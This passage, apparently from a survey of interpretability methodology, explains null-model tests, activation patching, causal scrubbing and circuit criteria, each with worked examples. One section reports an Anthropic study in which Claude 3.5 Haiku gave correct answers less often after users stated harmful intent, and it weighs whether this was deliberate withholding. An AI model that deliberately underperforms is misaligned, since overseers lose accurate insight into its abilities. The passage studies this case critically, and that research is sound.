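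If a saliency map depends on what the network has learned, it should change a lot in both tests. Plain gradient maps did, and so did maps from GradCAM, which makes a coarse map from a late layer of the network. Guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient map that discards negative values while working backwards through the network, was popular for its crisp pictures. Its maps hardly changed as the weights were randomized, and the same was true of Guided GradCAM, which combines the two methods. For a network trained on shuffled labels, guided backpropagation still highlighted most of the digit.

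Two other methods, integrated gradients and the product of gradient and input, gave mixed results. Both give each pixel a positive or negative score. After randomisation, the signs no longer agreed with the original map, and the rank correlation between the signed maps fell to about zero almost at once. But the outline of the bird in the test photograph was still visible after several blocks of layers had been randomised, so someone who only looked at the maps could have taken them for a legitimate explanation.

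For comparison, Adebayo and colleagues ran an edge detector, a classical tool that marks sharp changes in brightness without using a network. Its output looked strikingly like some of the saliency maps. They explained the resemblance for a network with one convolutional layer, where the gradient at a pixel depends on which of the units around it are active. In a uniform patch of the image, every pixel has the same pattern of active units around it, so the gradient is the same throughout. At an edge the pattern changes, and the edge shows up in the map even if the weights are random. Methods that multiply by the input have a simpler problem, since an image multiplied by random numbers still looks like the image, especially when the background is black.

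Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, objected that the result depends on the task. An image of a handwritten digit contains nothing but the digit, so a correct map for the trained network highlights the digit, and an untrained network may also respond mainly to it. The two maps then agree without any fault in the method.

They therefore designed tasks for which a trained network should depend on other parts of the image. In one, they deleted the bottom half of some digits and trained a network to tell whole digits from halved ones. In another, they joined two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. Guided backpropagation now gave visibly different maps for trained and untrained networks, and for the joined photographs it highlighted only the espresso.

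Yona and Greenfeld's evidence shows that Adebayo and colleagues overstated their case in calling methods such as guided backpropagation independent of the model. But that evidence consists mostly of example pictures, and it does not justify guided backpropagation for ordinary use. A person debugging a classifier usually has photographs with one central object, and on those the map looks much the same whether or not the network has learned anything.

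### Language models with random weights

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, by Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, gets its title from a similar demonstration with text. The researchers randomised all the weights of BERT, an older language model from Google. They then fed it 300 sentences from film reviews and averaged its activations over each sentence. Several principal components, the directions along which the activations vary most, correlated with whether the review was positive. A simple probe also predicted sentiment better than chance on sentences it had not been trained on.

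Multiple testing could account for some of the correlations. Checking twenty components in each of BERT's twelve layers, for example, would take 240 tests. But multiple testing doesn't explain the probe's success well, because a chance pattern should not carry over to new sentences. Unlike the dead salmon's brain, which received no information about the photographs, the random BERT does receive the words of the review, and its random arithmetic scrambles them without erasing them. If "awful" always produces roughly the same scrambled pattern, a probe can learn that the pattern goes with bad reviews. The probe's success is then a real result, but it reflects regularities in English more than anything about BERT.

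Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, did the corresponding experiment for SAEs. They used the Pythia models, from 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, and trained SAEs on several versions of each:

- the ordinary trained model;
- the model with all its weights replaced by random numbers of the same average size and spread;
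- the same, except that the model kept its trained embeddings, the vectors it looks up for each token (a word or piece of a word);
- the model as it was before training began;
- a control in which each occurrence of a token got a fresh random vector, so that no token had a consistent meaning.

They then scored the SAE features automatically. One language model reads passages on which a feature is active and writes a description of the feature. A language model then reads passages with some tokens marked and uses the description to judge whether the marked tokens activate the feature. A high score means the description predicts the feature's activity well.

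In the largest model, scores for the trained and randomised versions overlapped, while scores for the control were near chance. The scoring can therefore distinguish structure from noise, but it cannot distinguish learned structure from structure already in the text. The gap between the trained and randomised versions was wider in the smaller models.

Heap and colleagues give a simple reason why an SAE might work on a random network. Suppose the activations at one layer really do have the sparse form x ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … that SAEs assume. Multiplying by a matrix of random weights W gives

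Wx ≈ f₁(Wd₁) + f₂(Wd₂) + …

The directions are new, but the f's are unchanged and therefore still sparse, so an SAE can still find them. Language probably has this form from the start, because any given word is absent from most sentences. Real networks also contain nonlinear steps. In toy experiments that included them, random layers seemed to preserve the sparse structure and perhaps add to it. Heap and colleagues leave open which effect matters more.

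Defenders of SAEs replied that the features from random networks are much less interesting. In *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update*, an online discussion of the result, one commenter pointed out that the sampled features from random networks each responded to a single token, and "active on this token" is about the easiest description to get right. Researchers at Anthropic had run the same control on a one-layer language model in 2023. They also found many single-token features and could make little sense of the rest.

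Heap and colleagues' own data support this reply. They measured how widely each feature's activity was spread over different tokens. In trained models the spread grew from layer to layer, as one would expect if later layers represent more abstract things, while in randomised models it stayed low. They object to researchers' use of the average description score as evidence of success, because it does not reflect this difference. They do not claim that SAEs find nothing in trained models that they don't also find in random ones.

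*Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026) separates the two cases more clearly, using a geometric measure of how unevenly an SAE's directions share the activation space. It compares SAEs trained by the same recipe on a small language model, SmolLM2-135M, and on a randomly initialised copy. The measure stayed within 1% of its theoretical minimum for the random copy and was higher for the trained model in all ten layers. This is only one pair of models, and an uneven dictionary need not have correct labels, but the comparison does show that SAE training alone doesn't produce the trained model's greater unevenness.

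### Randomising the dictionary instead of the network

A null model can also keep the trained network and degrade the interpretability tool, for example by substituting random directions for neurons. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) cites Bolukbasi and colleagues, who read the passages that most activated random directions in BERT and found coherent themes about as often as they did for its neurons.

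*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) compares sparse autoencoders (SAEs) with three partly random baselines. An SAE has an encoder, which decides which features are active, and a decoder, which holds the dictionary of directions. In the "frozen decoder" baseline, the directions stay at their random starting values and only the encoder learns. In the "frozen encoder" baseline, the patterns that trigger each feature stay random, and only the activation thresholds and the decoder learn. In the "soft-frozen" baseline, the directions can change as long as each keeps a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting value. The main experiments used Google's Gemma-2-2B model and dictionaries of 73,728 features.

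| Measure | Trained SAE | Baselines |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Share of variance reconstructed | 0.85 | Soft-frozen 0.79, frozen encoder 0.60, frozen decoder 0.58 |
| Accuracy of automatic descriptions | 0.90 | Soft-frozen 0.88 |
| Reading a concept from one feature | 0.70 | Frozen decoder 0.70, frozen encoder 0.65 |
| Editing one fact without disturbing others | 0.72 to 0.74 | Soft-frozen up to 0.78, frozen encoder 0.63, frozen decoder 0.57 to 0.62 |

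The first row is for one SAE design and the others are for a second. The third measure is the most worrying. For each concept, such as a positive review or a programming language, the researcher picks the feature that best separates examples from non-examples. With 73,728 features to choose from, some random ones will do well. The salmon study had the same problem, but here the number of candidates grows with the size of the dictionary.

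The other rows are less damaging than they look, because the soft-frozen SAE is far from random. A cosine limit of 0.8 lets each direction turn by about 37 degrees. In a 2,304-dimensional space, two random directions are almost always nearly perpendicular. A direction that starts perpendicular to a real feature can turn until its cosine similarity with that feature is 0.6, so the SAE can still learn a good deal within the limit. The baselines with a fully frozen part are the stricter null models, and they fall well short on reconstruction and on editing facts.

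Korznikov and colleagues also trained four kinds of SAE on artificial activations whose true features were known. They generated the activations from 3,200 directions in 100 dimensions, some active far more often than others. All four kinds reconstructed about 71% of the variance, but one recovered 43% of the true directions and the other three only 7% to 9%, nearly all of them the most frequently active ones. If real networks resemble this artificial data, a good reconstruction score is weak evidence that an SAE has found the right features, and a rare feature could easily be missing from the dictionary. Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm".

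Results since then depend a lot on the task and on how random the baseline is. In *Where You Measure Decides What You Measure* (2026), a trained dictionary scored about 2.1 times as high as an untrained one on an ablation-based measure, but only 1.19 times as high as a soft-frozen one. Trained SAEs did much better in *Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching* (2026), which matched equivalent terms across different collections, such as two biomedical vocabularies. It compared them with a random dictionary of the same size and average number of active features. Under a rule fixed in advance, the paper would keep its title only if the SAE was significantly ahead on at least 12 of 16 comparisons, and would describe its contribution differently if the random dictionary came close on 8 or more. The random dictionary did worse than the raw activations on every comparison.

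A null model can even score higher than the trained one. *Causal Dimensionality of Transformer Representations* (2026) counts the SAE features whose activity influences the model's output by more than a set amount. The count was 328 for the trained SAE, 225 with a random decoder and 3,040 with a random encoder. The raw count is therefore not a reliable measure of an SAE's quality, because a random encoder switches on nearly every feature, and many more of them then influence the output a little.

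### The null test, step by step

Méloux and colleagues turn the comparison into a formal hypothesis test that works for probes, circuits, saliency maps and other methods.

1. Choose a kind of null model that keeps the network's architecture but destroys the computation in question, for example by drawing new random weights.
2. Choose a number T that measures how good an explanation is. For a probe, this could be its accuracy on new data.
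3. Apply the method to the real network and record the result, T_obs.
4. Create B null models, and apply the method to each of them from scratch. A probe has to be trained again on every one.
5. Count the null models whose T is at least as high as T_obs, and compute

p = (1 + count) / (B + 1)

The added 1 stands for the real network. If that network were another random one, its score would be equally likely to rank anywhere among all B + 1 networks, so it would come first with probability 1/(B + 1), which is the smallest possible p-value. The minimum is exactly 0.05 with 19 null models and about 0.0099 with 100. Twenty are enough to get below 0.05, at 1/21 or about 0.048, but only if the real network beats all of them. If one null model does as well, p rises to 2/21, or about 0.095.

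Twenty draws are also enough for only one test. If a researcher tests each of twelve layers separately, a Bonferroni correction requires p ≤ 0.05/12, which takes at least 239 null models. The researcher can use fewer by defining T as the score of a network's best layer and scoring each null model on its own best layer too.

Méloux and colleagues tried the test on three probing tasks, with 100 null models each. For sentiment in film reviews, probes on every layer of the trained BERT did much better than guessing, but no layer differed significantly from the randomised networks. For parts of speech, only the middle layers differed significantly. The third task was to predict the latitude and longitude of places from their names, using a small Pythia model. The null models for this task kept the trained embeddings and randomised everything above them. The embeddings alone explained about 45%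 of the variance in location. Random layers reduced this to about 38%, while trained layers raised it slightly, and in the final layers the difference between trained and random was about 25 times the spread among the null models. So training these layers did add something to the model's representation of geography, but much of what a probe finds there comes from the embeddings.

The non-significant sentiment result means only that this probe, on these data, gives no good evidence that BERT has learned about sentiment. BERT may still have learned something about it. Its advantage over random networks grew in the later layers, and averaging over a whole sentence may have discarded what the model does with phrases such as "not bad".

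This test doesn't require retraining, and some null models take almost no compute. Méloux and colleagues suggest randomly rotating the activations at one layer, randomising a single block of the network, or shuffling the labels or inputs, each of which takes at most one extra run of the network. They warn that different null models are suited to different questions. Shuffling the labels would not have exposed the problem with the random BERT, for instance, because its activations do carry information about sentiment, so a probe with the true labels beats one with shuffled labels. A random rotation is useful for testing a claim about single neurons, because it mixes them together, but useless for testing an ordinary linear probe, which can learn the rotated direction.

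The test is one item on a longer list of what Méloux and colleagues think a paper should report:

- the behaviour it explains, and for which inputs;
- how much the best explanation still gets wrong;
- whether the evidence singles out one explanation or leaves several, which they treat as the deeper problem;
- how far the result varies with the data, the random seed and the choices made in the analysis;
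- which null models the finding beat;
- whether the claim is descriptive, predictive, causal or mechanistic, and which alternatives remain open.

They exempt exploratory work.

### What a hit on a random network means

Critics can fairly say that the comparison with the salmon is misleading, because a random network performs real computation on real inputs. Adebayo and colleagues already noted that untrained image networks have useful structure built into their architecture, and that an explanation could be informative about that structure. Heap and colleagues allow that SAEs may correctly describe a random network as passing on the sparse structure of its input. On this view, a positive result on a null model is often true but uninteresting.

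Méloux and colleagues answer that researchers should then measure the trained network's advantage over the null model. The null test doesn't undermine the claim that BERT's activations contain information about sentiment, which would be true of almost any network that receives the words. The claim that BERT has learned to represent sentiment is about training, so it requires evidence of that advantage. Papers usually mean the second claim, but a comparison with random guessing supports only the first.

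This reply depends heavily on which null model a researcher picks, and it is easy to pick one that is too weak. *PhysSAE* (2026) applies SAEs to networks that solve equations from physics and looks for features that follow physical quantities across space and time. Every quantity easily passed a test against shuffled values, because shuffling a quantity's values over the grid of points destroys its smoothness, and almost anything such a network computes is smooth. *PhysSAE* instead used five untrained networks and a set of networks trained on other equations as null models, and required a feature to beat 95% of their scores. Networks trained on a different problem are an especially good choice, because they show what training produces in general.

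The opposite complaint is that the standard is too low. Méloux and colleagues call the removal of dead-salmon results "a very low bar", and Yona and Greenfeld thought a carefully designed randomisation test might be too weak to separate good saliency methods from bad ones. The bar is low, but popular methods failed to clear it for years, in part because few people had checked.

Beating a null model leaves most of an explanation untested. Training changes almost everything in a network, so a trained network will differ from a random one on many measures unrelated to the claimed mechanism. Plain gradient maps passed both of Adebayo and colleagues' tests, which shows that the maps depend on the network but not that they mark the pixels the network relied on.

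## Testing claims about mechanisms by intervention

Comparing a trained network with random ones shows what training added to its activations, but not whether the network uses it. Jing Huang and colleagues found in a 2023 study that activations can closely track a concept yet have little or no effect on a model's predictions, even in tasks that involve the concept (cited in Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024, *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*).

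Testing whether a model uses some piece of information requires an intervention, which also makes the claim easier to refute. If an attention head carries the location of a landmark, replacing its activation with one from a sentence about a landmark in another city should change the city the model names.

### Activation patching

The standard experiment is activation patching. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) explains it with a model that completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris". A researcher runs the model on this clean prompt and stores one component's activation. They then run the model on a corrupted prompt, "The Colosseum is in", and replace the component's activation with the stored one. If the model now answers "Paris", the component matters for recalling the location.

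Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, give the usual score for a component k as the result after patching minus the result before:

Δ(k) = F(corrupted prompt with k patched) − F(corrupted prompt)

F is often a difference between two logits, the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities. Suppose F is the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome", and equals 4 on the Eiffel Tower prompt and −4 on the Colosseum prompt. If patching one component raises F from −4 to 1, then Δ = 1 − (−4) = 5, out of a possible 8, and the model now gives "Paris" a higher probability than "Rome". If patching another component raises F only to −3.8, then Δ = 0.2, which is evidence against the claim that this component supplies the location.

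A high score is weaker evidence than it may seem, because the patched component might store the Eiffel Tower's location or might only pass the words "Eiffel Tower" to a later component that does. Researchers can also patch in the opposite direction, from the Colosseum run into the Eiffel Tower run, and this can give a different result. For example, if two components carry the same information, restoring either one may be enough to bring back "Paris", while overwriting only one of them has little effect.

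### What a circuit has to satisfy

A claim about a circuit covers many components at once. Wang and colleagues proposed three criteria for their Mary and John circuit, and later work has mostly used versions of them.

A circuit is faithful if it behaves like the whole model when it runs on its own. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, measure this by the average gap between their scores on a task, so that lower numbers are better:

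F(M, C) = average over examples of |score of model M − score of circuit C|ᵏ, with k = 1 or 2

A circuit is complete if it includes every component the model uses for the behaviour, including backups that do the same job. To test this, a researcher removes the same components from the circuit and from the full model. If the full model then performs much better than the circuit, it is using components that the circuit leaves out. A circuit is minimal if removing any one of its components makes it less faithful to the model's behaviour. Without this requirement, the entire network would count as a perfect circuit for everything it does. Completeness is the hardest criterion to check thoroughly, because a circuit with only 20 components has more than a million subsets to remove.

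To run a circuit on its own, researchers must also decide what to do with the rest of the network. They can set the missing activations to zero, to their average, or to their values on another prompt. For instance, a model should complete "The war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19" with a number above 73. For the other prompt, Shi and colleagues replace 1973 with 1901, which keeps the same kind of sentence but removes the need for a number above 73.

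### Causal scrubbing

In 2022, researchers at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, proposed causal scrubbing, a way to test a whole explanation at once. The method makes all the replacements that should do no harm if the explanation is correct.

Suppose a researcher wants to test a hypothesis about a network that takes three numbers and outputs whether either of the first two is greater than 3. The hypothesis is that component A checks the first number, B checks the second, D combines the two results, and C does nothing useful.

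1. Pick an input, such as (5, 6, 7), and work backwards from the output.
2. For each component that matters according to the explanation, pick another input on which it should have the same meaning. For A, (8, 0, 4) will do, because 8 is also greater than 3. B needs a different one.
3. Replace everything the explanation calls irrelevant, including C's activation and the numbers A is supposed to ignore, with values from random inputs.
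4. Run the network with all these replacements together, repeat for many inputs, and compare its average loss with that of the original network.

If A also depends on the third number, the replacements will scramble that information and performance will probably fall. Redwood Research prefers to use activations from other inputs as replacements, rather than zeros or averages, because this keeps a component's usual range of values and removes only its connection to the current input. The claim being tested is that the component carries no relevant information, not that the network could work without it.

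The first results were mixed. Each account of a mechanism was scored by how much of the model's performance it recovered, where 100% is the original loss and 0% is the loss with shuffled labels. An account of how a small network recognises balanced parentheses recovered 88% or 84% when it specified parts of the mechanism, and 72% when it specified all of it. The other case was induction, in which a model continues a sequence it has seen before, for instance completing "Vernon Dursley and Petunia Durs" with "ley". A simple account of induction recovered only 35%. It recovered 86% after the researchers expanded it to let information flow through more pathways, including comparisons of three consecutive tokens instead of one.

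Causal scrubbing was clearly useful for improving an explanation, but its percentages are hard to interpret. A few months later Buck Shlegeris, one of its inventors, wrote of such scores, "I don't really know what those numbers mean." A score of 72%, for example, could come from several small omissions or one serious mistake. Shlegeris later described the work's main contribution as negative results about interpretability, which he said had led the team to abandon the field. Another commenter replied that explanations of toy models had often done well, including one of modular arithmetic (addition that wraps around like the hours on a clock).

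A wrong explanation can also score well. If being a doctor and being a man always go together in the data, as in the earlier translation example, causal scrubbing cannot distinguish a detector for one from a detector for the other. Omitting components can even raise an explanation's score. Some networks have components that suppress a rule of thumb where it would fail. On examples where the rule works, scrambling those components improves performance, so an explanation that omits them scores better than it should.

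### Published circuits put to the test

Shi and colleagues turned the criteria for circuits into statistical tests with a definite pass or fail.

- **Equivalence:** on a random example, the circuit and the full model should be about equally likely to get the higher score. The test counts how often each wins and allows a deviation of 0.1 from one half.
- **Independence:** after a researcher removes the circuit, the scores of the remaining network should have no statistical relation to those of the original model. If they do, the remainder still contains information relevant to the task.
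- **Minimality:** removing a connection from the circuit should matter more than removing an irrelevant one. To find out how much an irrelevant one matters, the researcher adds random paths to the circuit and removes connections from those. The test then compares each real connection with this reference, with a Bonferroni correction for the number of connections.

They applied the tests to two synthetic circuits, compiled into networks from known programs, and to four circuits that researchers had found in trained transformers.

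| Circuit | Behaviour | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two synthetic circuits | Reversing a sequence; computing the proportion of x's | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction | Continuing a repeated sequence | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Docstring | Predicting the next variable name in Python documentation | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Indirect object | Completing the Mary and John sentence | Fail | Fail | Fail |
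| Greater-than | Choosing a later year | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The two circuits that failed every test came from GPT-2 small, OpenAI's 2019 language model, and the other two came from toy transformers. Shi and colleagues could remove about half the connections in the greater-than circuit, and about a fifth of those in the indirect-object circuit, with little effect on faithfulness.

A circuit that fails these tests may still be useful. The equivalence test depends only on which score is higher, so a circuit that did slightly worse than the model on every example would fail. But a circuit passes the equivalence and independence tests when the data show no significant discrepancy, which is easier with fewer examples. Shi and colleagues did not measure how often a bad circuit would pass.

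They also ran easier tests against random circuits. The indirect-object and greater-than circuits were significantly more faithful than random ones containing 90% of the network. Even a large random circuit usually lacks some of the connections that the published circuit needs, which makes this result less surprising, but it still shows that the published circuits are far from arbitrary. As of 2024, the best-known circuits included important parts of the network but did not meet the ideal definition of a circuit. Researchers have since built shared benchmarks for circuit-finding methods and asked how many different circuits fit the same behaviour.

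### Predicting a particular change

Causal scrubbing is mostly used to test predictions that a network's output will stay the same, while interchange interventions test the bolder prediction that it will change in a specific way. Interchange interventions belong to causal abstraction, a framework for deciding whether a simple algorithm accurately summarizes a complicated network. Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* traces the method to work by Atticus Geiger and colleagues from 2020 onwards, initially on how language models handle negation.

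The researcher first writes down an algorithm. For the Mary and John task, it could have two steps: determine whether the repeated name came first or second, then answer with the other name. Next, the researcher chooses a place in the network that is supposed to hold the result of the first step. They run the model on "Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", but replace the activation at that place with the one from the version that begins "John and Mary". In the algorithm, this changes the first step's result from "second" to "first", so the answer should become "John", which is wrong for the sentence. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of cases in which the network gives the answer the algorithm predicts.

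Early versions could only test places that researchers had thought of. Distributed alignment search (DAS) looks for a direction in the activations by gradient descent, training it to produce the predicted answers. If v is a direction of length 1, patching from input A into input B changes B's activation to

h_B + (v·h_A − v·h_B)v

The intervention changes only the component along v. Using distributed alignment search (DAS), Wu and colleagues found a direction for the position of the repeated name in GPT-2 small's residual stream, the running total to which every component adds its output. Its interchange accuracy rose from about 11% just before layer 8 to about 70% after it.

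A match on final answers still leaves the steps in between largely unchecked, according to Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2024), in *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*. Their axioms, which they presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2025, borrow from methods for analysing computer programs. The researcher has to supply a function α that translates activations into symbols a person can understand, and a function γ that translates the symbols back. Four statements must then hold on at least a share 1 − ε of inputs:

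- after every step, the symbols read from the network match those that the explanation has computed from the original input;
- each step of the explanation gives the right symbols when it starts from the network's own activations;
- replacing the network with the explanation up to any step leaves the final output unchanged;
- replacing any single step leaves it unchanged too.

The first of these, for example, is

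Pr[α_i(first i steps of the network on x) = first i steps of the explanation on α₀(x)] ≥ 1 − ε

Checking each step separately is not enough because errors can add up. If each of ten steps is wrong on a different 5% of inputs, the whole explanation is wrong on half of them. Palumbo and colleagues point out that a well-known analysis of a network for modular addition gave evidence corresponding to the second and fourth statements but not the first and third. They supplied the missing evidence, and also worked out a new explanation for a network that decides whether logical formulas with ten clauses and up to five variables can be true. That network seems to read the formula clause by clause and then try the 32 possible assignments of true and false.

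An axiom is easy to check, since a researcher only has to count violations on test inputs and compute a confidence interval. Finding an explanation complete enough to check is harder. Palumbo and colleagues have done this for small networks with narrow tasks, and they say their axioms may not be sufficient in every case.

### Ruling out rivals: the withheld answers

For large models, researchers usually have only partial explanations, but they can still use interventions to decide between competing ones. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (November 2025), researchers gave Claude 3.5 Haiku 129 two-choice questions. The model answered all of them correctly, but its accuracy fell to 48.1% when the question followed a statement that the user intended harm. The researchers considered three explanations for the drop.

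The model might have come to believe the wrong answer. One test of this used a feature that is normally active on correct answers. The feature was weaker after the harmful statement, but in about 93% of cases it was still more active on the correct answer than on the wrong one. This is fairly good evidence that the model still recognised most of the right answers, although the test was correlational and relies on the feature's label being accurate.

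Alternatively, the attention heads that select an answer might have selected the correct one, and a later layer might have overridden it. The heads should then have attended more to the correct answer, but they often attended more to the wrong one, so something had interfered before the heads selected an answer.

The third explanation was that features for refusing a request disturbed those heads. The researchers identified one feature that is active when the model turns down a harmful request and offers an alternative. When they steered against it, pushing the activations away from the feature's direction, accuracy rose to 93%. They got the same effect by steering only the inputs that determine where some middle-layer heads attend. This result ties the feature to attention much more closely than the first experiment does.

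In these heads, the refusal feature interacted with features for harmful phrases, which lowered attention. This interaction was 3.4 standard deviations below the average for 1,000 random pairs of features. The refusal feature hardly interacted with the correct-answer feature, so the researchers had to give up the natural guess that it suppresses that feature directly.

If the explanation is right, weakening the harm feature on the correct answer should also help, but it did not do so consistently. Strengthening the feature on the wrong answer worked more reliably and raised accuracy to 81%. Anthropic suggests that the model may gather its assessment of harm from many layers, so that weakening one feature is not enough. This is plausible but untested. The word "withholding" is also somewhat doubtful, because an accuracy of 48.1% is about what guessing between two options would achieve, so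 the model was not reliably choosing the wrong answer. This fits Anthropic's description of muddled attention better than it fits a deliberate strategy.

Anthropic asks readers to treat the work like preliminary results at a lab meeting. The order of the experiments is still a good model, because each explanation implied something about the heads or the output that could have been false. A further control would be to steer other features equally hard and check whether that also restores the answers.

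### When a patch misleads

The result of a patch depends on the prompt it comes from. If the researcher in the first example patches from "The Eiffel Tower is in" into "The Louvre is in", even the component that supplies the location will have little effect, because both answers are "Paris". The choice of replacement can matter just as much for whole circuits. When Shi and colleagues replaced missing activations with ones from corrupted prompts, removing the indirect-object circuit did more damage than removing the entire network, but this did not happen when they used zeros instead.

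Metrics can disagree too. Lan and colleagues warn that switching between logits and probabilities can change which components rank as most important. Wu and colleagues give an example in which a model assigns 50.5% to the right name and 49.5% to the wrong one. A patch that lowers the right name's probability to 50.25% removes about half of the logit difference but doesn't change the model's answer.

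Backup components, which compensate when another component fails, cause the opposite error. GPT-2 small has backup heads for the Mary and John task, so a researcher who ablates only the main head may wrongly conclude that it does nothing. To avoid this, the researcher needs to watch the later heads or ablate them as well.

A patch can also put the network in a state that no ordinary input would produce. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) shows how easily this happens. Suppose all natural activations lie within a circle of radius 1 centred on the origin. Combining the first coordinate of (1, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, 1), both on the circle's edge, gives (1, 1), which is outside the circle at about 1.41 from the centre. The paper also reports patched activations outside the natural distribution for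 three common methods, including SAEs and DAS.

The unusual part of a patched activation is often harmless because it doesn't affect the rest of the network. But if the patch switches on a pathway that the network never uses on real inputs, the output changes as predicted for the wrong reason. Grant and colleagues stress that the harm depends on the claim. An unusual pathway may be acceptable if a researcher only wants to show that a direction can control the output.

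### An argument about an illusion

Makelov and colleagues described a clear case of this in 2023. Their toy network takes a number x, computes three hidden values (x, 0, x), and outputs twice the second plus the third, so it returns x. The first hidden value has no effect on the output, the second is always zero, and the third carries the signal.

Patching from an input of 5 into an input of 1, along a direction that combines the first two hidden values equally, changes the hidden values from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1). The output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, just as it would if the patch had found where the network stores x. The patch changes the output because its direction combines the first value, which differs between the inputs but doesn't affect the output, with the second, which affects the output but is the same for every input.

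They found something similar in GPT-2 small. DAS discovered a direction for the position of the repeated name in the layer 8 MLP, a block of neurons that earlier work had found unimportant for this task. Patching this direction removed 46.7% of the logit difference between the two names, but only 13.5% after they took out the part of the direction that later weights map to zero. Patching the whole MLP slightly increased the difference in favor of the right answer. By contrast, patching a direction in the residual stream removed 140.7% of the difference, enough to reverse the average preference, and still removed 127.5% in a comparable test. They also found an effective direction in the MLP after replacing its weights with random ones, so the method fails a null test there too.

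Wu and colleagues replied that these directions are facts about the network's geometry, not illusions. They argued that Makelov and colleagues' test would also reject the correct direction. In the toy network, they took the direction of the third value, removed the part that the output weights cancel, and patched from input 5 into input 1, which gave an output of only 1.8.

That number depends on leaving the remaining vector at its shortened length. If it is rescaled to length 1, the output is 5 again. The illusory direction also gives 2.6 without rescaling and 5 with it. Either way, the test does not single out the illusory direction in this network. Makelov and colleagues had acknowledged that the distinction is artificial in the toy case, because rotating the hidden values makes the two directions swap roles.

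The dispute is therefore about real models. Wu and colleagues noted that the MLP direction changed only 4.2% of answers, which they considered a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues had argued that a single component which removes half the logit difference is important, because three such components would together change the answer. Wu and colleagues also criticised a second experiment, on facts such as the location of the Eiffel Tower, because it trained each direction on one pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. This objection is convincing for the experiment on facts but does not apply to the one on names, which Makelov and colleagues tested with new names and sentences. Both groups found the position signal in the residual stream after layer 8 and agreed that the model stores it there, but they disagreed about what a successful intervention elsewhere means.

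In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) added hidden pathways to four language models with up to 7 billion weights and made sure none was active on any test prompt. By switching the pathways off, they could tell which patches depended on them. On a task about choosing "he" or "she", 81% to 100% of DAS's successes relied mostly on the planted pathways when these involved neurons outside their normal range. Measuring how unusual the patched activation looked did little to identify the misleading patches, which often looked more natural than the genuine ones on this task.

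A better check was to force later neurons back into their range on ordinary inputs and measure how much of the effect disappeared. Liu and Chen also retrained DAS on GPT-2 small with a penalty for unusual activity in later layers. After retraining, under 5% of its successes on the pronoun task depended on visible planted pathways, down from nearly all.

In models without planted pathways, at most 0.8% of successful standard patches seemed to depend on neurons outside their normal range. This supports Wu and colleagues' view of how common the problem is. The exception was Qwen2.5-7B. When Liu and Chen barred DAS from using the direction it had originally found and the main direction of variation, 49 of the model's 154 successful patches on subject–verb agreement seemed to depend on out-of-range neurons. However, the check caught at most 2.6% of misleading patches when every neuron stayed within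 its range and only the combination was unusual, compared with 80% to 94% when planted pathways pushed single neurons out of range.

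## Whether the evidence can single out one explanation

Two explanations of the same network can pass the same tests and still contradict each other. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if enough data of the available kind would determine its value uniquely. Interpretability researchers have borrowed the term to ask whether the evidence rules out all but one explanation. New sentences could settle whether the neuron that might detect doctors or men detects one or the other, but a circuit can remain ambiguous even after a researcher has tried every possible input.

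### A network with a spare part

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives an example small enough to check by hand. A network takes an input X, which is 0 or 1. Two components, A and B, each copy X, and the network outputs "A or B", which is 1 if at least one of them is 1. A and B therefore always have the same value, and the output always equals X.

Suppose a researcher tests a circuit by setting everything outside it to zero and comparing its output with the network's. With B at zero, the output is still X, so A alone is perfectly faithful. B alone is too, as are A and B together. Only the empty circuit fails, because it always outputs 0. More data cannot single out one of the other three circuits, because there are only two possible inputs and all three match the network on both.

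Preferring the smallest circuit still leaves a tie between circuits A and B. Swapping them does not change the network, so a criterion that treats them alike cannot be used to choose between them. But they are incompatible accounts of the mechanism because they put the computation in different places.

Researchers can tell the circuits apart by forcing single components to a value. If they force A to 1 while X is 0, the network outputs 1, but the circuit containing only B outputs 0, because interventions on components outside a circuit don't affect it. The table shows the share of inputs on which each circuit's output differs from the network's, assuming that X is 1 half the time.

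| Circuit | No intervention | A forced to 0 | A forced to 1 | B forced to 0 | B forced to 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A only | 0 | 1/2 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 |
| B only | 0 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| A and B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Neither | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 | 1 |

Only the circuit with both components is right every time. It also meets the completeness criterion for circuits, which the A-only circuit fails because removing A breaks that circuit but leaves the network working. The minimality criterion counts against the two-component circuit because one of its components is redundant, so a researcher who requires every component to be necessary will reject the correct explanation.

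### Two sources of ambiguity

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* separates two problems that lead to this kind of tie. One is underspecification, where many models fit the same observations equally well. It mainly affects methods that predict without intervening, such as probes, saliency maps and SAEs. Dombrowski and colleagues, for example, altered images so that a classifier's output stayed the same while the saliency map changed arbitrarily. The usual remedy is to allow fewer explanations, for instance by permitting only linear probes or penalising complexity.

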